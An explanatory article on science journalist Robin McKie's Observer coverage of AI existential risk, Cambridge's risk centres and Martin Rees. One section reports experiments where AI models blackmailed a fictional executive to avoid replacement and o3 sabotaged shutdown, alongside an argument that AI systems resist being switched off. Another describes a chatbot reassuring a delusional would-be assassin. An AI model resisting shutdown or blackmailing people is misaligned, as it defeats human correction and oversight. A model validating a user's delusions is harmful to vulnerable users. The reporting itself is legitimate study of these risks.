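# Robin McKie's Observer reporting on scientists' warnings about AI risk

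## McKie's career and how McKie judged scientific warnings

Robin McKie is a British science journalist who was science editor of The Observer, a London Sunday newspaper, for about four decades. He has written mostly about genetics, human origins, medicine and the environment. His known reporting on the risks of artificial intelligence consists of two features about researchers who study dangers to humanity. The first, from 2018, is about transhumanism, the movement to use technology to extend human lifespan, bodies and minds beyond their natural limits. The second, from 2023, is about academics at Cambridge.

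Two features are thin evidence of a journalist's view of AI risk. The rest of McKie's career helps fill the gap, because a science editor repeatedly has to judge how much a newspaper should make of a qualified person's warning about something that has not happened yet.

### Three terms

An existential risk is a threat that could end humanity or permanently destroy most of its potential. A permanent collapse of civilisation would therefore count even if people survived it, but a war that killed millions would not if the survivors could rebuild. Journalists can check a weather forecaster's record, but they could never report that a forecast of extinction had come true. They have to judge such a warning on the argument and evidence available beforehand.

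Superintelligence means a machine intelligence that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. A chess program that no grandmaster can beat is not superintelligent, because it can only play chess. Many researchers who consider AI an existential risk have superintelligence in mind.

A report frames its subject, or suggests how to see it, through its choice of headline, sources, order and emphasis. In January 2011, for example, Our World, the web magazine of the United Nations University, carried McKie's Observer report under the headline "GM Crops Key to Human Survival Says UK Chief Scientist". The headline attributes the claim to the chief scientist, but a reader who skims will remember the part about human survival. An editor could have led the same story with the price of grain or with the crops' opponents. Reporters seldom write their own headlines, so a headline is weaker evidence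 of what they think than their choice of people to interview.

### From Glasgow to The Observer

McKie took an honours degree in mathematics and psychology at Glasgow University, according to the encyclopedia.com entry *McKie, Robin*. He worked as a reporter on the Edinburgh Evening News, then as science correspondent of the Times Higher Educational Supplement until 1982, and became science editor of The Observer in 1984. The Guardian, The Observer's sister paper until 2025, said he held the post for 40 years, while others said 42. Counting from 1984 to the spring of 2025 gives about 41.

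His title varied too. He is science and environment editor on the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Robin McKie* page and science and technology editor on Our World's older contributor page, *Robin McKie*. Press Gazette, the British journalism trade magazine, named him Science and Technology Journalist of the Year for 2013. In early 2014, the Medical Journalists' Association gave him a citation for a feature on zebrafish research.

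McKie's books show more of his judgement than his prizes do. For children he wrote *Robots* (1986) and *Nuclear Power* (1985), which sets out the arguments for and against nuclear energy. In 1987, after the reactor accident in Ukraine, he co-wrote *Chernobyl: The End of the Nuclear Dream*. That title now looks wrong, since nuclear reactors still supply around a tenth of the world's electricity, though publishers have a large say in titles and he had co-authors.

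*African Exodus* (1997), which he wrote with the palaeoanthropologist Chris Stringer, has held up better. At the time, some researchers argued that modern humans had evolved in several parts of the world at once, over some two million years. Stringer and McKie argued that they had arisen in Africa and begun to spread about 100,000 years ago. Robert Coontz, who reviewed the book for the magazine *Earth*, wrote that the two "blast away at the rival idea". Geneticists have since mostly agreed with them, but have added that the migrants interbred with Neanderthals along the way. So McKie did not automatically give each side of a scientific dispute equal space, and was willing to argue for an answer where he thought the evidence had settled a question.

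### Dolly the sheep

In his best-known report, on the front page of The Observer on 23 February 1997, McKie revealed that scientists at the Roslin Institute near Edinburgh had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an udder cell of a six-year-old ewe. Most biologists had thought this impossible because specialised cells were supposed to stay specialised. McKie did not believe it was possible either when he first received the tip, according to Wilson (2012) in *British journalism's greatest ever scoops*, a Press Gazette series that puts the Dolly story at number 24.

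The doubt was reasonable. Harry Griffin, the Roslin Institute's assistant director, recounts in *Dolly* that the team made 277 reconstructed eggs, implanted the 29 that seemed to be developing normally, and got one live lamb. But DNA tests had confirmed that Dolly was a clone, and the journal *Nature* had accepted the paper. The experiment still hadn't been repeated a year later, when the science reporter Robert Lee Hotz told fellow science writers in his talk *Dolly, Dr. Seed, and Five Issues that Need Study* that no laboratory had matched the result. Soon afterwards, teams in Hawaii, Japan and New Zealand provided some confirmation by reporting cloned mice and calves.

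The report also started an argument about whether McKie had broken *Nature*'s embargo. Every Friday, *Nature* sends journalists a summary of its coming papers so they can prepare stories early, but they must hold those stories until the following Wednesday evening. The Dolly paper was due on Thursday 27 February. McKie published on the Sunday before, and popular accounts often say that he broke the embargo.

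Hotz's account is more favourable to McKie. The Italian news agency ANSA carried the announcement on the Friday, and at least three Italian newspapers followed on the Saturday, a day before The Observer. McKie was not normally party to *Nature*'s embargo arrangement, and the journal later concluded that his 1,000-word story rested on his own reporting and at least one confidential source. Under an embargo, reporters see a paper early in return for agreeing not to publish before a set time, so a reporter who has not accepted early access is not bound by it. Hotz presents the episode as an example of journalists' inability to honour embargoes, although the facts in the account largely clear McKie. If the confidential source had learned of the paper from *Nature*'s release, the embargo did leak, even though McKie had not agreed to it.

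Whoever was first, McKie's story set off the rush of coverage. Reuters, the Associated Press, CNN and the BBC picked it up the same night, and The New York Times and The Times of London scrambled to match it in later editions. In the first week, the institute, its commercial partner and their public relations firm answered more than 2,000 phone calls.

The article's tone is more relevant than its timing to how McKie handles alarming science. Griffin, whose weekend was ruined by the article and who had no obvious reason to be generous, writes that McKie "had resisted taking a sensational line" but had raised fears about human cloning. Griffin thought the press in general exaggerated these fears. He noted that the institute received few letters, which suggested to him that the public was calmer than the reporters. He also noted that several of the cloned lambs had died late in pregnancy or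 soon after birth, which made any attempt in women grossly unethical. Hotz similarly complained that the press preferred "speculative ethics" to the hard question of whether anyone could clone a human at all.

McKie's approach can be partly defended. A technique that works in one mammal may well work in another, and a newspaper that left this out would have hidden the reason most readers cared. Britain outlawed reproductive cloning in 2001, which it could hardly have done without public discussion of the possibility. When Dolly died in 2003, opponents of cloning took her death as proof of its dangers. McKie was more cautious, writing in The Observer that a sample of one could not show where the animal's weakness had come from.

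### The sale of The Observer

The Observer, where McKie had spent his career, changed owners in 2025. The paper dates from 1791 and had belonged to the Guardian's parent group since 1993, according to ABC News' *World's oldest Sunday newspaper, the UK's Observer, sold*. In December 2024 the group agreed to sell it to Tortoise Media, which the former Times editor James Harding had helped to launch five years earlier. The group published its last edition of the paper on 20 April 2025.

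Every journalist on the paper could take voluntary redundancy instead of moving to Tortoise. Ponsford and Maher report in *Rachel Sylvester named Observer political editor as around half staff leave title* that about half of the 70 staff did so, and around six more took jobs at The Guardian. They say that the political editor, Toby Helm, was leaving, but do not mention McKie. McKie's retrospective article and podcast interview came out that same month, which looks like a farewell, but the timing alone does not show that he left, or on what terms. No announcement about the science editor's post has been found, nor any article by McKie from after the sale.

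### Climate change, cold fusion and the millennium bug

In the retrospective, "What I've learned after 40 years as the Observer's science editor", McKie calls climate change the most striking story of the job and says he took pains to record scientists' warnings about it. The Guardian's podcast Science Weekly broadcast an interview with him on 15 April 2025. The programme's description, *What 40 years as Observer science editor has taught Robin McKie* (2025), lists among its topics the structure of DNA, misinformation about HIV and AIDS, and why cold fusion and the millennium bug "failed to live up to their ...".

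McKie thought one of these warnings was worth decades of attention, while the other two stories fizzled. The more useful ways to tell them apart are the evidence behind each claim, whether other people could reproduce it, and whether anyone acted on the danger before it arrived. Prominence doesn't separate them, since all three made front pages.

Cold fusion, which was more a promise than a warning, is the easy case. In March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons told a press conference at the University of Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion, the reaction that powers the sun, in a jar of heavy water at room temperature. Their evidence was that the apparatus gave off more heat than they could explain by chemistry. Fusion on that scale should also have released enough neutrons to kill them, but both men were unharmed. Laboratories around the world tried the experiment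 within weeks. Most found nothing, and the few positive reports did not hold up. By the end of the year, a panel for the US Department of Energy had judged the evidence unpersuasive.

When McKie reported on Dolly in February 1997, the evidence was one lamb from one laboratory, which was not obviously more than Fleischmann and Pons had. But the Roslin scientists had put their work through peer review before announcing it, DNA tests addressed the most obvious possible error, and other teams later cloned other animals. A reporter can check the peer review and the DNA tests on the day of the announcement. Confirmation by other teams takes time, and a reporter who publishes before then risks being wrong.

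Independent researchers have confirmed the evidence for climate change, whereas they could not reliably reproduce cold fusion. Scientists showed in the nineteenth century that carbon dioxide traps heat. Instruments in Hawaii have tracked the gas's rise since 1958, and separate groups in Britain and the United States, using different methods, have found the same warming. In the best-known check, the physicist Richard Muller, who distrusted the existing temperature records, rebuilt them with a team at Berkeley and reported in 2011 that the warming was real. Researchers have also gone back to projections from the 1970s onwards and found most of them close to what followed. They can make that comparison because the world has slowed the growth of emissions but has not acted fast enough to remove the danger.

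McKie took care to record this warning, and the evidence seems to support that choice. His writing on the subject was not always pessimistic. After the Copenhagen climate summit of December 2009 ended without a binding treaty, Our World ran an article of his headlined "Why All Is Not (yet) Lost from COP15".

A science editor who has learned from cold fusion to distrust excited announcements can also err by dismissing a sound warning. In the 1990s and after, a small number of scientists and journalists denied that HIV caused AIDS. Thabo Mbeki's government in South Africa listened to them and delayed the supply of antiretroviral drugs. Researchers at Harvard later estimated that the delay caused more than 330,000 deaths.

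The millennium bug is harder to classify than the podcast's description suggests. Programmers had saved computer memory by storing years as two digits, so at midnight on 31 December 1999 many computers would treat the new year as 1900. Some newspapers predicted that aircraft would crash and power stations would fail. The night passed quietly, and the bug became a well-known example of a false alarm.

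The engineers who worked on it reply, with good reason, that little went wrong because they had repaired the software in time. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on the work. Technicians could confirm the fault beforehand by setting a test machine's clock forward and watching it fail. Some systems that were not repaired did fail. At a hospital in Sheffield, a computer that miscalculated mothers' ages gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong results for the risk of Down's syndrome.

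Sceptics answer that countries such as Italy and Russia prepared late and spent little, yet came through about as well as Britain did. This is strong evidence against the view that all the spending was necessary. It is weaker evidence against the claim that the danger was real, because those countries relied less on old date-dependent systems, and suppliers had already corrected much of what they did use. Most likely, the fault was real, the repairs prevented a good deal of damage, and the predictions of general collapse were wrong anyway. If so, the description of the bug as falling short of its hype is accurate, but the people who warned about it were still right to do so.

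## The 2023 feature on Cambridge's AI and existential risk researchers

In July 2023, McKie wrote in The Observer about the claim that AI might wipe out humanity, under the headline "Apocalypse not now? AI's benefits may yet outweigh its very real dangers". The occasion was a plan at Cambridge for a new Institute for Technology and Humanity. McKie quoted two academics there: Stephen Cave, the philosopher who was about to run the institute, and Eleanor Drage, who studies how AI affects inequality. Cave said of the fears of extinction, "These fears are exaggerated".

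One of the three research centres joining the institute existed because its founders thought those fears deserved serious study. McKie gave it one clause.

### CSER and the "Terminator centre"

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) grew out of a chance meeting between Huw Price, a Cambridge philosophy professor, and Jaan Tallinn, a software engineer who had helped found Skype. Tallinn said in pessimistic moments he thought he was more likely to die in an AI accident than of cancer or heart disease. Price then introduced Tallinn to the cosmologist Martin Rees, who had written a book about catastrophic risks. In November 2012 the University of Cambridge announced that the three were proposing a centre to study "extinction-level" threats from biotechnology, nanotechnology, extreme climate change and AI.

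Their argument about AI went back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who pointed out in 1965 that designing machines is intellectual work. A machine that surpassed people at all such work could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Price and Tallinn added that human brains prove that matter can think, and that the size of the skull limits brains but not computers. The resulting machines would not have to hate people to endanger them. Price said people are driving gorillas towards extinction without hostility, simply by arranging the environment to suit themselves.

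Price argued that nobody knew whether any of this would happen, and that the stakes were high enough to justify investigating. A sceptic could reply that the same reasoning would justify research into almost any imaginable disaster. Price's best answer was that scientists avoided AI risk in particular for fear of looking silly. He told the Associated Press reporter Hui (2012), in *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans*, that it "tends to be regarded as a flakey concern".

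Much of the press made the Cambridge work look sillier. The BBC's *Risk of robot uprising wiping out human race to be studied* opened with a picture of the Terminator and reported that the scientists thought it "dangerous" to dismiss a potential robot uprising. The article later quoted Price's actual worry, about "machines that are not malicious, but machines whose interests don't include us". The headline's "uprising" implied machines with a grievance, an argument Price had taken care to avoid. On the trade site ITPro, Millman's *Cambridge University boffins to combat rise of the machines* promised ways to see off a "Terminator-style threat" but mostly quoted Price accurately. *Terminator studies and the silliness heuristic*, a post on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, collected more of these headlines, including one that announced a "Terminator centre", and noted that red-eyed robot heads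 invariably illustrated them.

### Three centres under one roof

The institute's second member, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, grew partly out of CSER. CSER's executive director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, helped develop the proposal that won it £10 million from the Leverhulme Trust, and Price became the centre's director. According to the University of Cambridge's *The future of intelligence*, Ó hÉigeartaigh intended the centre to build on CSER's work on high-level AI and to put those concerns "in a broader context", alongside matters such as autonomous weapons. Stephen Hawking opened the centre in October 2016 with a speech, reprinted in the University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity*. He warned of weapons, economic disruption, new ways for the few to oppress the many, and an AI with "a will that is in conflict with ours".

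Cave and Drage both worked at the Leverhulme Centre, so when Cave called the extinction fears exaggerated, he was disagreeing with an idea that had helped lead to the centre's creation. Observer readers would have learned something from hearing about this disagreement.

The third member, the Centre for Human-Inspired AI, builds AI systems. One of its doctoral students was working on software that lets people with severe disabilities type with their eyes.

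### "These fears are exaggerated"

Cave's remark came weeks after the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the best-known warning on the subject on 30 May 2023. The one-sentence statement begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and puts the danger alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Leaders at Meta did not sign, but the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

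The statement gives no probability and no date. Someone who put the chance of extinction at one in a hundred could sign it, since governments spend heavily to prevent disasters much less likely than that. Cave objected to the size of the fears. He could be right that many people overestimated the danger, and the signatories could still be right that reducing it should be a priority. The headline's "not now" adds a third claim, about timing. A reader who confused these claims would think Cave had answered the statement, when his quoted remark barely addresses it.

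Cave was not complacent about technology either. At the institute's launch that November, he said that people in stable countries find it hard to imagine losing their peace and prosperity, although new technologies have often brought upheaval. In the BBC's *Cambridge University launches Institute for Technology and Humanity*, he said the results could include "the collapse of democracy and all-out war". In the University of Cambridge's *Ensuring technology benefits humanity*, he urged people to think about AI's worst cases in advance to avoid them. In these remarks, the danger comes from what societies do under strain, while CSER's founders also worried about what the machines might do.

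### The crossbow at Windsor

McKie instead listed the harms of unemployment, disinformation, data hoarding, facial recognition and chatbots' influence on their users. He illustrated the last with the case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who entered the private grounds of Windsor Castle on Christmas Day 2021 with a loaded crossbow and told a police officer that he was there to kill the Queen. Chail had been confiding in Sarai, a companion he had created on the chatbot app Replika. They exchanged more than 5,000 messages, according to the BBC's *How a chatbot encouraged a man who wanted to kill the Queen*. He had joined the app on 2 December, so they averaged over 200 messages a day.

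The case is a weaker example than it looks, because the chatbot, Sarai, did not give Chail the idea or the weapon. According to Hilliard (2023), *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard*, published three months after McKie's feature, Chail told a psychiatrist that he had conceived the plan in early 2021. He was searching online for the royal family's Christmas arrangements in September and bought the crossbow on 9 November, more than three weeks before he first spoke to Sarai.

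The chatbot, Sarai, made a bad situation worse. When Chail asked whether he was mad or delusional, it replied that it did not think so, and when he asked about going after his target earlier than planned, it reassured him. He expected to die and be with Sarai afterwards, which he later called quite a big motive. The psychiatrist treating him at Broadmoor, a high-security hospital, believed that Chail had been psychotic and that loneliness and depression had left him particularly vulnerable to the chatbot's encouragement.

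Sarai had also told Chail that his purpose was to live. Chail told the police that he gave himself up because he remembered a woman saying this, though an officer had already seen him and was walking towards him. The case supports the claim that chatbots are dangerous for people who are losing touch with reality, because a program that mostly agrees with its user will tend to encourage whatever state of mind the user brings to it.

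### Where the 22% and the 8% come from

Drage warned McKie that a few corporations were gaining control of AI and that women made up only 22% of the industry. *Who Makes AI?*, a study of films that Drage wrote with Cave, Dihal and colleagues, takes the same figure from a 2020 article by Ayanna Howard and Charles Isbell. The figure almost certainly comes from the World Economic Forum's earlier *Global Gender Gap Report 2018*, in which the Forum and LinkedIn found that 22% of AI professionals worldwide were women.

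That number comes from LinkedIn's count of members who listed AI skills on their profiles, wherever they worked. About a fifth of them worked in education, so it is not quite a count of the AI industry. It was also nearly five years old when McKie printed it. A month earlier, the World Economic Forum's *Global Gender Gap Report 2023* (2023) had put the share at 30% for 2022.

About half of the apparent rise is a change in measurement. The 2018 report put the share between 21% and 23% over the previous four years, while the new method gives about 26% for 2016. Real growth was therefore roughly four percentage points in six years, and progress since then has been hard to see. Drage's figure was out of date, but her point holds. In LinkedIn's latest analysis, as reported by Carrier Management (2026), women hold 27% of AI roles at AI companies and 13% of executive posts. According to Fortune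 (2026), they made up 26% of 2025 hires for American jobs requiring AI skills.

The other figure, that 8% of AI scientists on screen are women, comes from the film study itself. Cave and colleagues began with 1,413 popular or prize-winning films, picked out the 142 that featured AI, and found 116 AI creators in 86 of them. Nine were female, including an alien from a *Transformers* film and the emoji who runs a company in *The Emoji Movie*. The 107 males include nine corporations run by men. These choices barely affect the percentage, because the human characters alone include seven women and 88 men, which makes about 7% of them women.

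The researchers argue that such films put women off careers in AI, especially by portraying AI scientists as geniuses, of whom 37 are men and one is a woman. This count cannot show that the films have that effect. Their evidence for the influence of role models includes a survey in which 63% of women in science and technology called Dana Scully of *The X-Files* a role model. 21st Century Fox, whose business included *The X-Files*, co-wrote the survey. Films may well affect women's career choices, but pay and hiring probably matter more.

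McKie's sourcing was narrow. The feature quoted only two people, colleagues at one centre who had recently written a paper together.

### Correction or omission

McKie served readers well by bringing the discussion back to people whom AI was already harming. Observer readers had probably heard that AI might end humanity, since newspapers had illustrated AI risk with killer robots for a decade and the May statement had just been on front pages around the world. They were less likely to have heard about facial recognition or about who was being hired to build the systems. Several of the statement's signatories ran the companies whose power worried Drage, and critics said at the time that talk of extinction made those companies' products sound impressive and drew attention away from their present conduct.

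But the signatories had not asked anyone to choose between preventing extinction and dealing with present harms. The Center for AI Safety said in the same press release that the world must also deal with harms "already being felt", and its director named misinformation and malicious use among them. Correcting a bad version of an argument is also different from leaving the argument out, and the feature presented the extinction warning only as something that Cave dismissed.

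A CSER researcher could have explained it in a few sentences. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023), a chapter in a book that Rees co-edited, sets out the reasoning. A system pursuing almost any goal has reason to gather resources and keep itself running, because it will fail if someone switches it off. Intelligence would not give it kind goals. Engineers cannot easily fix this by rewarding the system for accepting shutdown, because it will resist if the reward is too small and try to provoke its operators into switching it off if the reward is too large. Burden also gives a serious objection, which the interviewer could have raised with Cave. Humans are intelligent without single-mindedly maximising anything, so advanced AI might not do so either.

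Leaving all this out was a mistake, even if the harms McKie described were real, and the feature's short length does not excuse it. When the institute opened, ITV's *University of Cambridge launches AI research centre to ensure technology benefits humanity* (2023) mentioned the May statement in one sentence before moving on to Cave. McKie had taken sides before, on human origins, where the evidence had come to favour one answer. In July 2023, though, prominent AI researchers still disagreed about the risk of extinction.

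### Jobs, chatbots and control since 2023

The warning about unemployment has come partly true. Economists at Stanford reported in 2025 that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, had fallen by about 13% relative to less exposed work. Older workers in the same occupations had mostly kept their jobs. Researchers at Yale and the Brookings Institution studied the whole American workforce that autumn and found no unusual disruption. Both findings can be right, since young people in a few occupations are a small part of the workforce. Fortune reports that American job postings for AI work have doubled since 2023, but these do little for a call-centre worker without AI skills. AI models have improved a great deal since the 2025 studies, so those studies are a poor guide to how far the losses will go.

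McKie's concern about chatbots looks more justified each year. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied responsibility. In January 2026 the chatbot company Character.AI and Google agreed to settle similar cases brought by several families. Allegations and settlements do not prove that a chatbot caused a death, but OpenAI's own estimate gives some idea of the scale. In October 2025 it said that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million users, that is around 560,000 people a week. Most of them were presumably ill for other reasons, but Chail's situation is no longer unusual.

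The evidence on loss of control supports the feature less well. In June 2025 Anthropic published an experiment in which researchers gave 16 leading models access to the email of a fictional company. In one version, the messages revealed that an executive was about to replace the model and was having an affair. Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in about 80%, but some other models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, did so far less often. The non-profit Palisade Research told OpenAI's o3 to allow itself to be shut down while it worked on a set of maths problems. The model sabotaged the shutdown in 7 out of 100 runs, and in 79 out of 100 when the researchers left that instruction out.

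Critics reasonably call these set-ups contrived. Anthropic's researchers had deliberately closed off the easier options, and o3 may have sabotaged the shutdown only because its training had rewarded finishing tasks. That second explanation is not very reassuring, because Burden describes the same behaviour, a system avoiding shutdown so that it can finish its task. The experiments do not show that extinction is likely, and Cave may still be right that some people overestimate the risk. But AI systems have now resisted their operators in real experiments, and an article that called the fears exaggerated should have explained why some people hold them.

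### What became of the institute

The institute opened on 21 November 2023 with Cave as director. Rees spoke at the launch, according to *Institute for Technology and Humanity launches in Cambridge* (2023), published by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). CSER's new director, the historian Matthew Connelly, talked to the university's writers about nuclear war and complained that much of the early history of nuclear weapons, which held lessons for AI, was still classified. The centres remained separate under the institute, which described itself at the launch as an "umbrella structure" under which each would carry on with its own work.

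The Institute for Technology and Humanity was still running in 2026. Cave is now its co-director and the academic director of the Leverhulme Centre, according to the institute's *Stephen Cave* page. Sonja Amadae directs CSER, and the Centre for Human-Inspired AI appointed a new executive director, Ramit Debnath, in March. CSER is part of the same institute as the man who told McKie that the fears about AI were exaggerated, and it still describes its subject as human extinction and the collapse of civilisation.

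## The 2018 feature on transhumanism, Martin Rees and the Oxford researchers

Five years before the Cambridge feature, McKie quoted one of CSER's founders, the cosmologist Martin Rees, in an Observer article about transhumanism. Rees had been warning about new technologies, including AI, since at least 2003, but McKie quoted him only on cryonics.

The article, "No death and an enhanced life: Is the future transhuman?", appeared in May 2018, days after Mark O'Connell's book about transhumanists, *To Be a Machine*, won the Wellcome Book Prize.

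### From artificial limbs to a union with AI

McKie started with artificial limbs and went on to cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope that doctors will one day revive them. He also reported the inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecast that humans would unite with AI around 2030. The evidence for these ideas is very uneven, although the order makes each look like the next step. Patients use artificial limbs every day. Nobody has revived a frozen person, although in 2023 a team in Minnesota transplanted rat kidneys that had been stored at very low temperatures. Kurzweil was mostly extrapolating from the growth of computing power.

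McKie told readers that the largest goals were remote and, for many people, "very fanciful". He also reported that some experts wanted the debate to start at once, a reasonable position if rules are easier to write before a product is on sale.

The description "very fanciful" has held up well for the predictions about the human body, but poorly for those about AI. Kurzweil expected AI to reach human level by 2029, and it has improved so quickly since 2018 that few people would now laugh at that date. Joining AI to human brains has gone much more slowly. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, put its first device into a patient in January 2024. The device lets paralysed people move a computer cursor by thought, which is impressive medicine but still a long way from a union with AI.

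The risk from AI comes up once in the feature, through Musk's view that people must merge with machines to avoid becoming redundant. Musk assumed that machines would soon do most things better than people, the claim a sceptical reader would most want defended. Even if he is right, his remedy is doubtful, because a person wired to a much faster machine would be the slow part of the pair, and an employer or an army could do better without the person.

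McKie contrasted enthusiasts such as Kevin Warwick, an engineer who has had electronics implanted in his own arm, with Blay Whitby, a specialist in the ethics of AI. Whitby feared a divided society, presumably between people who could afford enhancements and people who could not. His fear is also a good answer to Musk, because if merging with machines is the only way to stay useful, anyone who cannot pay for it becomes redundant.

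Miah, who appears in the feature, called it "a really great article" in *understanding transhumanism* and promised a podcast to add a few points after the online responses.

### Rees and the posthuman future

Rees appears in the feature as a critic of cryonics who would rather end up in an English churchyard than in "a Californian refrigerator". The remark expresses a preference and gives no reason to think that cryonics will fail. It could also lead readers to think that Rees rejects transhumanism as a whole, when in some ways he goes further than the transhumanists.

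Rees expects a new species to succeed humans, probably beyond Earth. In *On Humanity's Tenuous Future*, an Undark interview about his book *On the Future*, which came out a few months after McKie's feature, he predicts that a few thrill-seekers will settle on Mars. Their bodies will be poorly suited to the conditions and they will be beyond the reach of regulators, so they will have every reason to redesign themselves with genetic and cyborg techniques, which he hopes governments will restrict on Earth. He thinks their descendants will probably be electronic and could travel to other stars, since they would need no air and would hardly age.

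Rees thinks people should welcome such beings taking over if they are conscious, but he finds the prospect bleak if they are not. The podcast host Daniel Faggella titled an interview with him *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*. Rees also wrote in *On the Future* that we can have "zero confidence" that the dominant minds a few centuries from now will have any emotional resonance with us, a line the New Statesman quoted in 2022.

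Martin Rees, one of the best-known scientists in Britain, thought that the future was transhuman in the long run. Since McKie was writing about that question, the refrigerator joke was a poor use of Rees.

### Fifty-fifty

Rees's most famous warning is in *Our Final Century* (2003), where he put the odds at "no better than fifty-fifty that our present civilisation on Earth will survive" until 2100. People often repeat this as the odds for the human species. A podcast summary on CSER's own website gives human beings a 50 per cent chance of surviving past 2100. Yetman (2026) quotes the sentence correctly, but the headline, *A Scientist From The Early 2000s Predicted Humanity's Odds*, wrongly applies it to humanity.

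The publishers had encouraged the mistake with a subtitle about a 50/50 threat to "humanity's survival". Rees had called the book *Our Final Century?*, and in *How soon will robots take over the world?* (2015) he complains that his publisher deleted the question mark and the Americans changed "Century" to "Hour".

The 50:50 figure cannot be used as an estimate of existential risk, because a collapse from which people recovered would not be an existential catastrophe. Rees told Undark that it was "most unlikely that our species would be wiped out", but that we would be lucky to avoid major setbacks this century.

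Turney (2003), in *Our Final Century by Martin Rees*, called Rees's estimate "eye-catching, but pretty much guesswork", because many of the dangers combine a very small chance with an enormous loss. An insurer can work out the odds of a house fire from thousands of earlier fires, but there is no such record for engineered plagues. Turney still worried that a few deranged people with access to new technology could make the odds worse. The former diplomat Crispin Tickell (2003) was more sceptical. In *A darker future for our pale blue dot*, he pointed to the long history of prophecies that the end was near, and professed "greater faith in human ingenuity and good sense".

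Turney's objection is the better one. Failed prophecies are a reason to distrust prophets, but the people who made them lived before laboratories could redesign a virus. Rees more or less concedes Turney's point in the 2015 article, where he calls scientists "rotten forecasters".

Civilisation's survival so far is also weak evidence against Rees, because both he and an optimist would have expected it. If the danger were the same every year, even odds of collapse over 97 years would mean a chance of about 0.7% a year. Rees would then have given civilisation about an 85% chance of lasting from 2003 to 2026, and an optimist would have said nearly 100%.

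Rees made one forecast that could be checked. He bet $1,000 that an accidental or deliberate release of an engineered pathogen would kill a million people by 2020, and said he hoped to lose. Covid-19 had killed a million people by the end of September 2020. Many virologists think it came from animals, but nobody has ruled out a laboratory accident, so there is still no agreement on whether his forecast came true.

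AI was on Rees's list in 2003, in the form of super-intelligent robots, but according to Turney it was biology that alarmed him most.

### Rees on AI since 2015

Rees wrote about AI at more length in his 2015 essay *Organic Intelligence Has No Long-Term Future*. He argued that experts who seem to disagree about AI differ mostly over "the rate of travel, not the direction of travel". Some expected machines to overtake people within decades and the more cautious thought it would take centuries, but few doubted that it would happen.

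His argument is that chemistry and metabolism limit the size and speed of living brains, and human brains may already be close to the limit. Computers have no such limit, and the Earth has billions of years ahead of it. On that scale, a difference of a few centuries doesn't matter, and human thought is a brief prelude to whatever machines do. He also asks whether the machines will stay docile. A powerful computer that got into the internet could manipulate the rest of the world, and might have goals unrelated to human wishes or treat people as "an encumbrance". Alternatively, people might merge with computers, the subject of McKie's feature three years later.

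The essay is persuasive about the very long run and less useful about the present. Policymakers mostly need to know how fast the change will come, because a government can leave the matter to its successors if it has two centuries to prepare, but not if it has twenty years. Agreement on the direction also settles less than Rees implies, since two researchers can both expect machines to surpass people and still disagree completely about whether the machines will be dangerous. Since Rees wrote the essay, progress has been far quicker than the cautious group expected.

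Rees remains "very skeptical" of AI takeover scenarios, according to the podcast Keen On America, which interviewed him the day after the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. He thinks catastrophe in the next 10 or 20 years is perhaps more likely than ever before, but from engineered pathogens or the failure of the networks that run electricity and the internet. Without those networks, he says, society could collapse in "two or three days".

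He took the same view in the House of Lords on 4 June 2026, in a debate on a bill to regulate AI. According to the transcript in Parallel Parliament's *Lord Rees of Ludlow debates involving the Department for Business and Trade* (2026), he noted that experts such as Hinton speak of human extinction and added, "This may be an exaggeration." He was more concerned about the breakdown or sabotage of electricity grids, GPS and the internet. He also explained that regulation would be hard because making a virus or planning a cyberattack requires very little, whereas a nuclear weapons programme needs large, conspicuous facilities that inspectors can find.

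The comparison works less well for AI than for viruses. Training the most powerful models takes enormous data centres, which are about as conspicuous as nuclear facilities, although a finished model is easy to copy. Rees's fears also partly overlap with Hinton's, because a capable AI system could attack the same networks, whether a criminal directed it or it acted on its own.

Rees's position in 2026 is close to what Stephen Cave told McKie in 2023. Not every founder of CSER would have strongly advocated the argument that the 2023 feature left out.

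### Bostrom and the Future of Humanity Institute

The feature does not mention Nick Bostrom, the Swedish philosopher who did much to connect transhumanism with AI risk. He co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 to encourage public discussion of using technology to enhance human capacities. According to his biography on the website Edge, the association grew to about 4,400 members.

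Bostrom's interest in catastrophe came out of this enthusiasm. According to *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (Ough, 2025), he was writing by 2001 that nanotechnology or machine intelligence might prevent humanity from reaching a transhuman future. This helps explain why the usual definition of existential risk includes the loss of humanity's potential as well as human extinction. Someone who expects people to live for centuries and spread through the galaxy will think a great deal depends on surviving the next hundred years. Critics can fairly reply that people who do not share those hopes have no reason to count their loss as a catastrophe, though they would presumably still want to survive.

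In 2005 the computing entrepreneur James Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, a small part of which paid for Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). In its early years the institute mainly studied the ethics of human enhancement. One of its first researchers, Anders Sandberg, was interested in copying human minds onto computers, and wears a medal with instructions for freezing his body after his death. When AI research sped up in the early 2010s, FHI largely dropped enhancement and turned to the dangers of AI.

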